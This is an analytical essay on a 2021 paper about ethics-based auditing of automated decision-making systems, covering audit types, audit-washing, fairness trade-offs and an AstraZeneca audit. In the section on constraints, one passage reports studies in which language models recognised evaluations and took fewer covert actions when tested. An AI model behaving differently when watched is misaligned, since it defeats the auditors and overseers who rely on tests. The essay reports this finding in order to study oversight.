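# Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems: the 2021 paper by Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi

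## What do the authors mean by ethics-based auditing?

Ethics-based auditing is a structured check of whether an organisation, or the software it uses to make decisions, behaves consistently with a stated set of ethical principles. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in July 2021, explains what such a check involves and how far others could rely on it. Jakob Mökander, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi wrote the paper while working at the Oxford Internet Institute. They had in mind software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job interview, or helps diagnose patients.

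By the time the paper was written, more than 75 governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had published ethical guidelines for AI, which largely agreed on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. But a programmer cannot run a test for "justice". Developers who interpret such a word strictly build something rigid, and a loose interpretation doesn't help them decide what to build. In interviews that Mökander and colleagues cite, software developers said that ethics mattered in principle but had little to do with the problems they faced at work.

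Vague principles also make it easier for companies to hide unethical practices. Floridi had earlier named some of the tactics, including "ethics shopping", which is choosing principles that fit what one already does, and "ethics bluewashing", which is making unsupported claims to look more ethical than one is. Guidelines were voluntary, and the industry had few tools for turning them into verifiable criteria. The 2021 paper proposes auditing as a way to bridge this gap between principles and practice.

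Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on auditing software against set standards of function and reliability. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms for ethical problems. By 2021, the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte were building tools for such audits, and the UK's data protection regulator had drafted an auditing framework. Mökander and colleagues thought there was still no theory of why these audits should improve how organisations govern their systems.

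### The systems under audit

The paper describes automated decision-making systems in two ways that do not quite match. In the introduction, they are autonomous, self-learning systems that make judgements with little or no human involvement. The working definition, borrowed from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, is much wider and covers the decision-making model, the code that runs it, the data it uses and the whole setting in which people use it. A simple scorecard that only advises a bank clerk fits this definition but hardly fits the description in the introduction. Mökander and colleagues use the wider definition in the rest of their argument, where they include simple decision trees and systems that leave the final decision to a person.

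Mökander and his co-authors count the setting as part of the system because an auditor who looked only at the code would miss failures caused by flawed requirements. Engineers tend to respond to a failure by looking for a broken part to fix, but most serious failures happen because the software did what its designers asked for, and that was the wrong thing.

According to the authors, autonomy, complexity and scalability make the ethical problems of such systems worse. People used to trace a machine's conduct to its user, owner or manufacturer, but an autonomous system adjusts its own behaviour after release, which weakens all of those links. Complexity also makes responsibility harder to trace, because the inner layers of a neural network can hide which cause led to which outcome. Scalability makes it harder to agree on the norms a system should follow, because one system can affect people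 in many countries, and even people not yet born. Systems can have each of these features to a greater or lesser degree.

Automation also changes when people make ethical judgments. A loan officer who applies a rule about "reliable" customers can stop and ask what the word means for a particular applicant. Once a bank automates the decision, somebody has already settled the meaning, probably months earlier and perhaps without noticing. The ethical thinking may not happen at all unless it happens at the design stage, which is why Mökander and colleagues want audits to run during software development as well as after it.

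### The definition, phrase by phrase

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing "an entity's present or past behaviour" for consistency with relevant principles or norms. They credit the definition to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can verify. Most phrases in the definition leave a choice open.

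"Structured process" means that the auditor follows a protocol, which the authors call a framework. The framework specifies what the auditor will examine, who the auditor is and which standards apply. The auditor may use software tools, consult the people affected or try to make the system fail. The auditor must also leave a record that others can follow.

The "entity" may be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, so an audit of a credit manager, a lending department or a scoring model would count as ethics-based auditing. The authors call these kinds of audit complementary. But a lender could truthfully report an ethics-based audit if the auditor had examined only its lending department and nobody had tested the model.

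The phrase "present or past behaviour" limits the audit to what the entity does now or has already done. A model that retrains itself next month will partly be a new object to audit, which is one reason the authors want auditing to be continuous.

The "principles or norms" are the baseline against which the auditor judges. The authors accept any predefined set that is "coherent and justifiable", whether it comes from the European Commission's expert group, the OECD or the organisation itself. They reason that companies will start using these systems before philosophers settle what fairness is, and that several well-known mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. They conclude that an organisation should choose a definition, announce it and defend it in public.

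The word "justifiable" is important, but the paper contains no test for it because it leaves the review of ethical theories out of scope. A lender could adopt the principle that it will treat all applicants "in line with our commercial policy", follow it perfectly and pass the audit. Mökander and colleagues would presumably reply that such a principle is not justifiable, but it is unclear who is entitled to make that judgement under their scheme. They do acknowledge that an ethics-based audit is not good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes, and that it helps only in combination with defensible values and sincere intentions.

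This is also why they write "ethics-based" rather than "ethical". An "ethical audit" could mean an audit carried out ethically, or the ethical use of automated systems in auditing a company's accounts. Mökander and Floridi repeat the point in a later case study and note that other researchers use "ethical audits" for the same thing. "Ethics-based" has the advantage of naming only the baseline, without implying that whoever passes is virtuous.

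The authors also call the mechanism "soft", because it does not have the force of law, and "formal", because the organisation officially states, documents and communicates it, unlike an unwritten rule. They call it "post-compliance" because it deals with what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. For example, a lender may break no law by steering anxious customers towards its most expensive loan, but an auditor could still find that this contradicts the lender's promise to act in its customers' interests.

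In practice, law and ethics are harder to separate. In ECP's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2018), a Dutch step-by-step guide that the authors reviewed, the user has to judge in a single step whether a system's goal and the way of reaching it are ethically and legally justifiable.

Ethics-based auditing is easy to confuse with publishing a code of conduct or with certification. A company that publishes a code of conduct sets a baseline, but an audit begins only when someone tries to demonstrate that the company keeps to it. Certification ends in an official document from a third party attesting that the holder has reached some level. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate but need not produce one, and a department inside the organisation can carry it out for purely internal use.

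### Who does what

The management of the organisation that builds or uses the system (the auditee, once an audit begins) remains mainly responsible for finding and dealing with ethical problems. The auditor has the narrower job of verifying what the auditee claims about its processes and systems, and ensuring that enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a person who wants to contest a decision. Regulators monitor organisations on behalf of the government and the people the decisions affect. Mökander and colleagues also want regulators to support voluntary audits, for example by creating standard reporting formats and criteria.

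Ethics-based auditing presupposes what the authors call operational independence, which means that the auditor must work outside the organisation's regular chain of command. They argue that this lowers the risk of collusion and keeps roles distinct, so that people can later identify who was responsible for which failure.

The independence requirement is weaker than it may sound. A government body or an outside contractor can meet it, but so can a specially designated function within a large company, whose staff are paid by the organisation they examine. In Mökander and colleagues' diagram of the roles, the auditor provides advice as well as review and assurance, so an auditor who recommends a repair this year may have to judge it next year. The paper's definition of independence does not remove this problem, which is well known to financial auditors.

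### One loan-scoring system, three audits

The authors distinguish three ways to examine a system, following a 2016 article by Brent Mittelstadt. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, a code audit examines the source code, and an impact audit examines the type, severity and prevalence of the effects. An invented example shows why they want auditors to combine the three. A lender's system scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 60. The lender has published two principles: applicants equally able to repay will be treated equally, and anyone it refuses can learn why.

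In the functionality audit, the auditor reads the design documents and interviews the team to find out what the score is supposed to capture. The auditor learns that the designers trained the model to predict which customers will bring in the most interest and fees, so someone who would repay early and in full scores badly. This contradicts the first principle. Reading the code alone would not have exposed the fault, because the code does what the designers wanted.

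The code audit finds that when an applicant's employment record is missing, one routine fills in "zero years", which nobody wanted. A nurse who has just arrived from abroad after a decade of work is therefore recorded as never having had a job. The design documents do not mention the routine, and the programmer who wrote it has left.

For the impact audit, the auditor takes 10,000 past decisions and compares applicants with similar finances. The system refused those from two postcode districts twice as often as the rest. Most residents of both districts belong to an ethnic minority, although the system holds no data on ethnicity. Tools such as SHAP, which calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, could show that the postcode lowered the scores, but Mökander and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind may not settle whether a protected characteristic affected the decisions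 indirectly, through another input. Other tools, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, treat the system as a black box and compare results, so an auditor can use them without seeing any code.

The frameworks the authors reviewed mostly share one procedure, built around an impact assessment. The authors present it in eight steps, which they attribute to the Information Accountability Foundation, a data governance organisation. They do not say where the three kinds of audit belong among the steps, but the loan case suggests a fairly natural fit.

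| Step | What happens in the loan case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the purpose | The lender states what the score predicts and why it automated the decision | Functionality audit |
| 2. Define standards or verifiable criteria | "Equal treatment" becomes a limit on the gap in refusal rates between similar applicants | The baseline |
| 3. Disclose the process, data use and parties | The lender lists its data fields, their suppliers and the firm that built the model | Functionality and code audits |
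| 4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment | The auditor compares refusals by district | Impact audit |
| 5. Evaluate whether benefits and mitigated risks justify use | Managers decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the system | All three audits |
| 6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is | The auditor tests the handling of missing records and the reasons that applicants receive | Code audit, with functionality audit |
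| 7. Document results and considerations | The lender files the findings and its reasons for acting or not acting | All three audits |
| 8. Reflect and evaluate periodically | The auditor repeats the tests after each retraining | All three audits |

Step 2 is probably more important than its one-line description makes it seem. On the same data, the lender fails if it tolerates a gap of two percentage points but may well pass if it tolerates thirty.

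None of the eight steps mentions an independent auditor, and an organisation could complete them all alone. The Foundation's own model assessment helps to explain this. It appears in *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models*, available from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (the PCPD), and has four sections: purpose, data, impact and decision. Their wording closely matches steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, while the other four steps have no section of their own. The organisation fills in the form itself, rating the significance and likelihood of benefits and risks as 1, 3 or 5, and excludes its own commercial gain. Under a separate "process oversight model", an internal audit group or an outside firm checks whether the organisation carries out its assessments honestly and competently. The eight steps therefore describe the assessment, which becomes an audit only when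 the independence requirement is added.

Readers will have some trouble tracing the eight steps to their source. The 2021 paper cites a January 2019 document by the Foundation, but a footnote in the PCPD document shows that the link in the paper's reference list belongs to a privacy report on Hong Kong's smart identity card.

### How the paper was made

Mökander and colleagues reviewed existing work and did not carry out an audit themselves. They searched five databases (Google Scholar, Scopus, SSRN, Web of Science and arXiv) for work that combined terms such as "auditing" or "assessment" with terms such as "fairness" and "algorithms". They concentrated on publications after 2011 and included 122 articles and reports. They then examined eight software tools and ten frameworks, including Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and Singapore's model governance framework.

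Mökander and his co-authors call their review "systematised", and it is not a full systematic review. The appendix on method gives the search terms but not the number of results or the reasons for excluding any. They chose frameworks and tools that were recent, relevant and produced by "reputable organisations", which is a loose criterion and may favour large institutions over critics. The paper's claims about the benefits of auditing, its limits and the conditions for its success are therefore based on reading and argument, together with other people's early trials.

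Mökander and Floridi (2021) had already given a first version of the benefits, best practices and constraints in a short commentary, *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*. *Minds and Machines* accepted the commentary on 9 February 2021, nine days before *Science and Engineering Ethics* received the longer paper, which reprints the commentary's table of constraints. The two are better read as short and long versions of one position than as independent support for each other.

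The published version lists modest funding from the Society of Swedish Engineers in Great Britain, which supported Mökander, and the Wellcome Trust, which supported Morley. Mökander and colleagues report no conflicts of interest. They thank Maria Axente, then Responsible AI Lead at PwC, for her input, and include PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit in their list of eight tools. Neither fact is a competing interest on its own, but PwC was one of the firms developing tools to help clients verify claims about their systems.

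## What can such audits achieve, and what can they not?

Mökander and colleagues rely on procedural regularity and transparency to explain why auditing should change how an organisation behaves rather than just produce more paperwork. They do not define procedural regularity, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) had described it as making decisions under announced rules and applying those rules consistently. A lender meets this standard if it uses the same rule for everyone, fixes the rule before it knows who will apply, and can reproduce any decision from the rule and the applicant's data. Mökander and his co-authors ask for transparency about the procedure rather than full disclosure of an audit's contents, which they think could harm privacy and expose trade secrets.

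### From records to trust

The argument has four steps:

1. Auditing makes an organisation follow regular procedures and keep records of them.
2. The records reveal the chain of causes behind a decision.
3. Anyone who can see this chain can work out who is responsible for a harm.
4. Knowing who is responsible supports accountability, and with it trust and good governance.

Auditing produces records almost by definition, since the auditor has to document the work so that others can follow it. Mökander and colleagues also argue that an organisation can check its own claims against a log of how developers designed and built a system.

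The idea that records reveal causes is mostly an assumption. Kroll and colleagues point out that a program logs only what its programmers set it to log, and that someone can rewrite a log to bear no relation to what the software did. Reading the code may not help either, because a machine-learning system's code contains the method of learning, not the decision rule learned from the data. The lender's log might show that an applicant scored 54 and that the system refused her, but not why her postcode lowered her score by ten points. Mökander and colleagues partly concede this. They write that audits reveal "(parts of)" the causal chain, and later list opacity among the things that make responsibility hard to trace.

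Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi argue more fully for tracing causes to the people responsible. An organisation should break its policies into tasks and make particular people answerable for them. This would help the nurse in the loan example, whose decade of work abroad was counted as "zero years" of employment. The records would identify the programmer who wrote the routine, the manager who released the system and the executive who set no rule for missing data, but they would not settle how to divide the blame among the three.

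Naming a responsible person does not make that person answer for anything. The authors accept this and say that people who breach ethical norms must face proportionate sanctions, but a voluntary audit brings no sanctions of its own. They also mostly assume that consistency and good explanations will produce trust. People might well trust an audited lender more, but the authors give little reason to think that this trust would depend on how well the lender actually behaves.

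Regularity is also compatible with bad rules, as Kroll and colleagues say. A lender that enters zero for every missing employment record treats all newly arrived nurses equally badly.

### Six potential advantages

The authors derive six advantages from this argument, but call them "potential and far from being guaranteed". Auditing can support decisions, because executives and legislators need to know what a system is doing before they can ask whether it is acceptable. It can increase public trust by giving people explanations they can act on. This also matters economically, since frightened or ill-informed societies may leave useful technology unused. Auditing also allows ethics and law to be aligned locally, so a hospital in one country and a bank in another can each adopt principles that suit their sector and legislation.

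An auditor who foresees harm can help prevent it, because developers can then change or reweight the input data, choose or constrain the model, or adjust its decisions afterwards. Auditing can also help balance conflicting interests. For example, a refused loan applicant wants an explanation, the lender wants to protect its model, and other customers want privacy. An authorised outside auditor can inspect what the public cannot. Auditing can also allocate accountability, by connecting executives with developers inside the organisation and by helping courts provide redress.

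Mökander and colleagues illustrate these advantages with existing tools but do not measure them. Some of the six conflict, although the paper describes them as mutually reinforcing. The more an organisation restricts sensitive material to an authorised auditor, the less the public can check for itself, and the more people's trust depends on the auditor's reputation. Local alignment has a bigger problem, because an organisation that is free to choose principles suited to its context can also choose them for convenience.

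### Ethics shopping and bluewashing

In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) contrasts ethics shopping, which means choosing principles to fit existing conduct, with improving that conduct to meet a public standard. He uses "bluewashing" for the digital version of greenwashing, and includes in it both unsupported claims and superficial measures. The 2021 paper concludes that auditing may counteract ethics shopping, because organisations must state their principles publicly and so invite scrutiny. It also concludes that auditing reduces the risk of bluewashing, because organisations can validate their claims.

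The claim about bluewashing is the stronger of these. If a lender advertises equal treatment but has never compared its refusal rates, its claim is unsubstantiated, and an auditor who compares them will either support the claim or refute it. But the audit protects against bluewashing only to the extent that the lender reports the results. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, warns that even technically rigorous evaluations offer little insight if developers report them selectively. The lender could publish the comparison by sex, which it passed, and leave out the comparison by district.

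Auditing looks much weaker against ethics shopping. In 2019, Floridi proposed a different remedy, clear and shared standards that the public accepts. He recommended the European Commission's guidelines because organisations could simply subscribe to them. Two years later, he and his co-authors let an organisation write its own principles. If a lender tolerates a gap of 30 percentage points in refusal rates because its own gap is 28, it is shopping for principles, yet it will pass the audit. The eight-step procedure requires an organisation to choose its criteria before it assesses impact. This helps with a new system, but a lender that has run its system for years already knows which criteria it would meet.

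Publicity still has some value, because the lender cannot quietly change a limit it has announced, and a journalist can ask why a rival accepts a gap of only five points. But Floridi had also warned that companies can combine the two malpractices by choosing principles that fit what they already do and then publicising them widely. Such a company could use a successful audit as advertising.

Floridi's 2019 article also describes ethics lobbying, the use of self-regulation to delay or weaken good legislation. The 2021 paper mentions this in its introduction, but its conclusion does not claim that auditing reduces it. The omission is probably wise, since a company could cite its voluntary audits as proof that legislation is unnecessary.

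### The audit-washing objection

Some critics think auditing can make misrepresentation worse. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 policy report from the German Marshall Fund, describes how a company that audits itself, or submits to an inadequate audit, can give false assurance that it complies with laws and norms. The company gains credibility, and the audit may distract people from the harm it was supposed to reduce.

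Companies are especially likely to gain false credibility when reviewers judge them by goals the companies set themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on the condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme, and these assessments check the programme against the company's own aims. One assessment submitted by Google suggested perfect compliance. In the same period, courts ruled against Google several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

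Facebook, now Meta, had a different problem, which was that it had given no guarantee that it would act on its auditors' findings. In 2018 it commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. In their 89-page report of July 2020, they called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that it would not make every change they wanted. The two cases show how audit-washing could happen but not how often it does, and neither was an ethics-based audit of an automated decision-making system.

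Mökander and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They require an organisation to publish and justify its principles, and they want regulators to authorise independent agencies to do the auditing, so that regulators keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions. They think private initiatives should be encouraged, but that power must not pass from the courts to private companies.

Mökander and his colleagues want the principles behind an audit to be published, which usefully lets people criticise a bad standard, but they allow a company to keep other parts of the audit private. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, and according to the German Marshall Fund, people could read the result only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. A company could publish excellent principles and still restrict access to its results in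 this way.

Authorised agencies would answer more of the objection. A company could no longer hire the most forgiving auditor, and a regulator could punish it for ignoring the findings. Mökander et al. also propose that when a system fails, both its owner and its auditor should lose their licences. This would give auditors a strong reason to be strict at first, but perhaps also a reason to keep quiet about failures they discover later. However, the agency, though external like Google's assessor, would still be judging the company by principles the company had chosen.

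An obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company set the standard. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", that external auditing is better but needs credible standards, and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which proposes involving civil society in European AI audits, argues that without common standards, companies can pick metrics that play down the risks of their products.

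Outside standards have not fully prevented audit-washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. It describes how a loosely designed standard can contribute to audit-washing, because an auditor can plausibly claim to comply with it without achieving what its creators intended. The choice of auditor also matters. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found that most proposed audit policies offered little guidance on auditors' independence or qualifications. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that even where the law requires independent audits, the habits of traditional auditing firms may weaken those audits.

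The 2021 paper's replies therefore deal fairly well with the worry that companies will find lenient auditors, but they do much less about lenient standards, the more serious part of the objection.

### Sixteen constraints

Even an honest organisation with a strict auditor would run into difficulties. Mökander and colleagues list 16 constraints in four groups.

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about what high-level principles mean; values conflict and require trade-offs; the side effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information |
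| Technical | Complex systems are opaque; audits can put private data at risk; step-by-step compliance checks do not suit software that changes constantly; tests may not predict behaviour in real use |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some sectors or groups more than others; ethical demands compete with incentives to innovate; audits are vulnerable to adversarial behaviour; the transformative effects of these systems challenge ideas of human dignity; audit frameworks can reinforce existing power relations |
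| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access or information; systems operate globally, while laws are national |

The most serious conceptual constraint is that values conflict, and better auditing cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a lender has 90 loans to give and 100 applicants in each of two groups. In Group A, 60 would repay, and in Group B, 30 would. If the lender can tell exactly who would repay and approves all of them, it approves 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. This satisfies equality of opportunity, which here means that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, but it violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates.

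To achieve parity, the lender can approve 45 applicants in each group. It must then refuse 15 people in Group A who would have repaid, and lend to 15 people in Group B who will default. It could satisfy both definitions only by also turning away creditworthy applicants in Group B, as the last row of this table shows.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Creditworthy applicants refused | Defaults |
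|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve equal numbers, creditworthy applicants first | 45 | 45 | 15 (all in A) | 15 (all in B) |
| Approve equal numbers, with the same chance for creditworthy applicants | 45 | 45 | 24 (16 in A, 8 in B) | 24 (1 in A, 23 in B) |

Someone who thinks that past discrimination left Group B poorer may favour equal approval rates, while someone who worries about burdening people with debts they cannot repay may not. An auditor can verify that the lender followed the rule it announced, but cannot choose the rule for it. Rules that depend on repayment are also harder to verify than rules about approval rates, because anyone can count approvals, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Mökander and colleagues argue that an audit can make the trade-off visible and give the people affected a say.

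The hardest technical constraint to overcome seems to be the gap between tests and real use. Kroll and colleagues explain that testing a system on some inputs reveals little about how it will handle others, even very similar ones. Rice's theorem also shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Auditors can still establish a great deal about particular programs, especially if the designers built them for inspection. Mökander and colleagues recommend continuous auditing of live systems as a partial remedy, but admit that auditors cannot ensure the compliance of systems that do not yet exist.

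Tests are even less reliable when someone wants to defeat them. The paper's example of such adversarial behaviour is Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. Language models make the problem harder. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reported that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. A code audit could in principle have found Volkswagen's cheating software, but it would not find a language model's learned ability to recognise tests, because nobody wrote that ability as lines of code.

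The other serious economic and social problem is unequal power. Companies have more computing power than public authorities and know more about their own systems, and industry representatives may use this advantage to obtain weaker standards. An auditor who finds a flaw may be unable to get the company to fix it, as Murphy's team discovered at Facebook. Auditing costs also burden small firms more, so a demanding scheme could strengthen the large ones.

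Automated systems may also slowly change the norms that auditors use to judge them, a danger that Mökander and colleagues single out for further research. For example, a lender's app might gradually lead its customers to see constant monitoring of their spending as normal, so few would object if an auditor then consulted them.

The main organisational obstacle is access. Owners want to protect trade secrets, and a proper audit can require more staff and computing power than the auditor has. Sometimes the necessary information does not exist, which is why the auditor in the earlier loan example had to compare postcode districts instead of ethnic groups. It is also unclear who should do the auditing, since internal auditors and paid professional firms may both lack objectivity. Mökander and colleagues say that auditing will be only as good as the institution behind it, and they suggest a public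 agency that approves some types of system before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

### Can it stay voluntary?

The paper at first describes ethics-based auditing as a "soft", voluntary mechanism, but in their discussion of access the authors write that such auditing is infeasible without "strong regulatory compulsion or cooperation from system owners". The two positions are consistent, because an owner who cooperates needs no compulsion. But the owners most willing to cooperate will often be those with the least to hide, and a lender that suspects its loan refusals are indefensible has good reason to decline an audit. A purely voluntary scheme would probably miss many of the systems that most need one.

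Mandatory audits would cover those systems, but Mökander and colleagues leave open what a regulator should require. It could require the audit and let each company choose its principles. That would keep the idea of going beyond the law, but the lender with the 30-point limit would pass again. If the regulator also set the principles, the auditor would be checking compliance with regulation, which the paper excludes from its scope.

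## What happened when companies tried it?

Whoever sets the principles, somebody still has to carry out the audit inside a working company. From early trials of tools and frameworks, Mökander and colleagues drew seven criteria for doing this well. An ethics-based audit should be:

- holistic: it treats the system as part of a wider social and technical setting
- traceable: it assigns responsibilities and documents decisions so that others can follow them up
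- accountable: it helps link unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions
- strategic: it aligns ethical values with the organisation's policies, strategy and incentives
- dialectic: auditor and auditee work together constructively
- continuous: it monitors and reports the system's effects over time
- driving re-design: its findings feed into the next version of the system

The authors call these criteria aspirational and doubt any organisation will satisfy all seven at once. But they think even imperfect audits "can make a real difference" to how organisations design and use their systems, a claim that can be checked against experience.

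Mökander and his co-authors require auditors to be independent, but their dialectic criterion makes that harder. They want the auditor to make sure that people ask the right questions and to develop methods together with the system's owner, which adds to the risk that auditors end up judging their own advice. The threat of losing a licence might keep auditors strict, but no licensing system existed in 2021.

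### AstraZeneca's audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to look for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published principles that its AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later it underwent an audit against these principles.

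Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed AstraZeneca for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. The company was funding Mökander's doctorate, and this relationship gave the researchers access. They acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce findings the company wants, and say they set clear boundaries about their role.

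An outside firm carried out the audit over 14 weeks in late 2021, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The auditors examined how the company governed AI as a whole, then looked more closely at selected projects. For both, they relied on interviews with decision-makers and samples of documentation. One employee, after questions about assumptions and paperwork, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" It was a process audit, which covers only an organisation's procedures and records. The auditors did not review code or datasets in detail, and they tested no AI system.

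Mökander and Floridi defend process audits because they need less access to secret code, and because better procedures can improve systems that the company has not yet built. But they accept that a process audit cannot verify claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. In the loan example, a process audit might have revealed that nobody had set a rule for missing employment records, but not that the system refused applicants from two districts twice as often as others, unless the lender had already counted refusals by district.

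#### Deciding what to audit

AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which systems its principles covered. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a wide one would add bureaucracy to methods the industry had used for decades. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using standard statistics.

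The company gave up on defining AI and listed examples instead. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helped assign patients to arms of a clinical trial was in scope because the result affected people. The company then rated each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, and required more oversight of riskier ones.

This was practical, but it left AstraZeneca without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for close examination. Mökander and Floridi mention this only briefly, though it seems one of the audit's most serious weaknesses. Even an honest company might put forward the projects with the tidiest records, and auditors without a list of the others cannot tell how typical those projects are.

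#### One company, several standards

AstraZeneca's business areas operate fairly independently, and the company let each develop its own way of governing AI within the published principles. Research and development built many of its own systems and drew on a central data office, and its staff tended to think of risks to patients and their data. The commercial side mostly used analytics software as a means to an end, and its staff thought of risk in financial or contractual terms. As a result, two departments could both report that they had dealt with the "high-risk" systems but mean different things by "high-risk".

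Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedures everywhere to check compliance with laws and rules, while adapting open-ended questions about risk to each business area. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues shift the emphasis in a follow-up paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2022). They point out that laws differ between countries and sectors, so checking a whole multinational against the same rules may not be feasible. They would use a common risk audit across the company and let local managers justify their own arrangements, which is easier to run but makes results harder to compare. Three of the paper's five authors worked for AstraZeneca and had helped shape the policies it describes.

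#### Data that nobody could see

AstraZeneca's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, so the auditors asked how project teams had collected and cleaned theirs. When the company had bought a system or developed it with partners, often nobody in the room could answer. One participant had asked an outside partner for the data "without success" and told the auditors to ask the partner themselves.

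If a company holds only its own developers to its principles, managers have a reason to send questionable projects elsewhere, which Floridi calls "ethics dumping". Mökander and Floridi suggest adding ethical criteria to purchasing rules and contracts, which would at least give the buyer a right to ask whether suppliers meet them.

Companies have been slow to try ethics-based auditing. In 2026, Ethisphere, a business that assesses corporate ethics programmes, reported that 86% of the companies it rates as the world's most ethical reserved a right to audit in their code of conduct for suppliers and other third parties. Only 24% had a provision on AI in the same code. The share with an AI provision is probably lower among ordinary companies.

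#### Preparing for the auditors

The clearest effect of AstraZeneca's audit came before it started, when managers who knew that auditors were coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. The deadline evidently helped, as the company had needed more than six months to write the principles and another year to spread them internally. Even during the audit, some parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining how to apply them.

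The audit also worried people. One interviewee described having to remind the team that they were doing this "to do the right thing" and not for the audit. AstraZeneca introduced an online guide, an internal advisory service and a review board for high-risk uses in the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the audit. The researchers had no similar unaudited company for comparison.

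### What it cost

AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit, a little more than one person's working year. The auditors' fees were extra, and neither paper includes the amount. Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", since technical tests would have taken more time.

The work surrounding the audit took much more staff time. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021, or roughly eight person-years of work. The audit depended on much of this work, because auditors need principles to judge against and records to read. A company of AstraZeneca's size can easily spare four people, but a start-up with 20 employees could not.

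Mökander and Floridi argue that businesses still have clear incentives to pay for an audit. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix if developers find it in testing rather than in design. That may justify testing software early, but it is a weak reason to buy a process audit in which nobody looked for bugs. The study does not report any savings.

### How the audit did on the seven criteria

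| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Partly met | The auditors studied people and procedures but left out the technical systems |
| Traceable | Partly met | They checked documentation for in-house projects but could not trace suppliers' data |
| Accountable | Unknown | The study describes no breaches and no sanctions |
| Strategic | Mostly met | The board had adopted the principles, and business areas built procedures around them |
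| Dialectic | Met | Auditors and staff discussed together how to measure fairness and other qualities |
| Continuous | Missed | The audit was a single event and did not monitor any system's effects |
| Driving re-design | Unknown | The researchers did not track changes to AI systems |

The audit did best on the dialectic criterion. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when the company's experts and the auditors debated the answers. They conclude that the main use of metrics in such an audit is to provoke ethical discussion, not to decide whether a system is ethical. That is a reasonable aim for a company that wants to learn, and this audit was meant for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers. It gives little help to outsiders who want to know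 whether they can trust the company's systems.

The most important unknown is whether auditing leads companies to re-design their systems. Mökander and Floridi state that they observed the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects on how AI systems behave. One employee said that working with the company's AI ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing a system. This is encouraging, but the employee was describing the team's advice, not the audit, and considering new points does not necessarily lead to changing a model.

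### What other auditors do

AstraZeneca is only one company, and it was unusually well prepared because drug companies have long experience with regulation and sensitive data. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) covers more organisations. Between April and August 2022, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who carried out or coordinated AI ethics audits at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five had internal auditors. The researchers had no outside funding.

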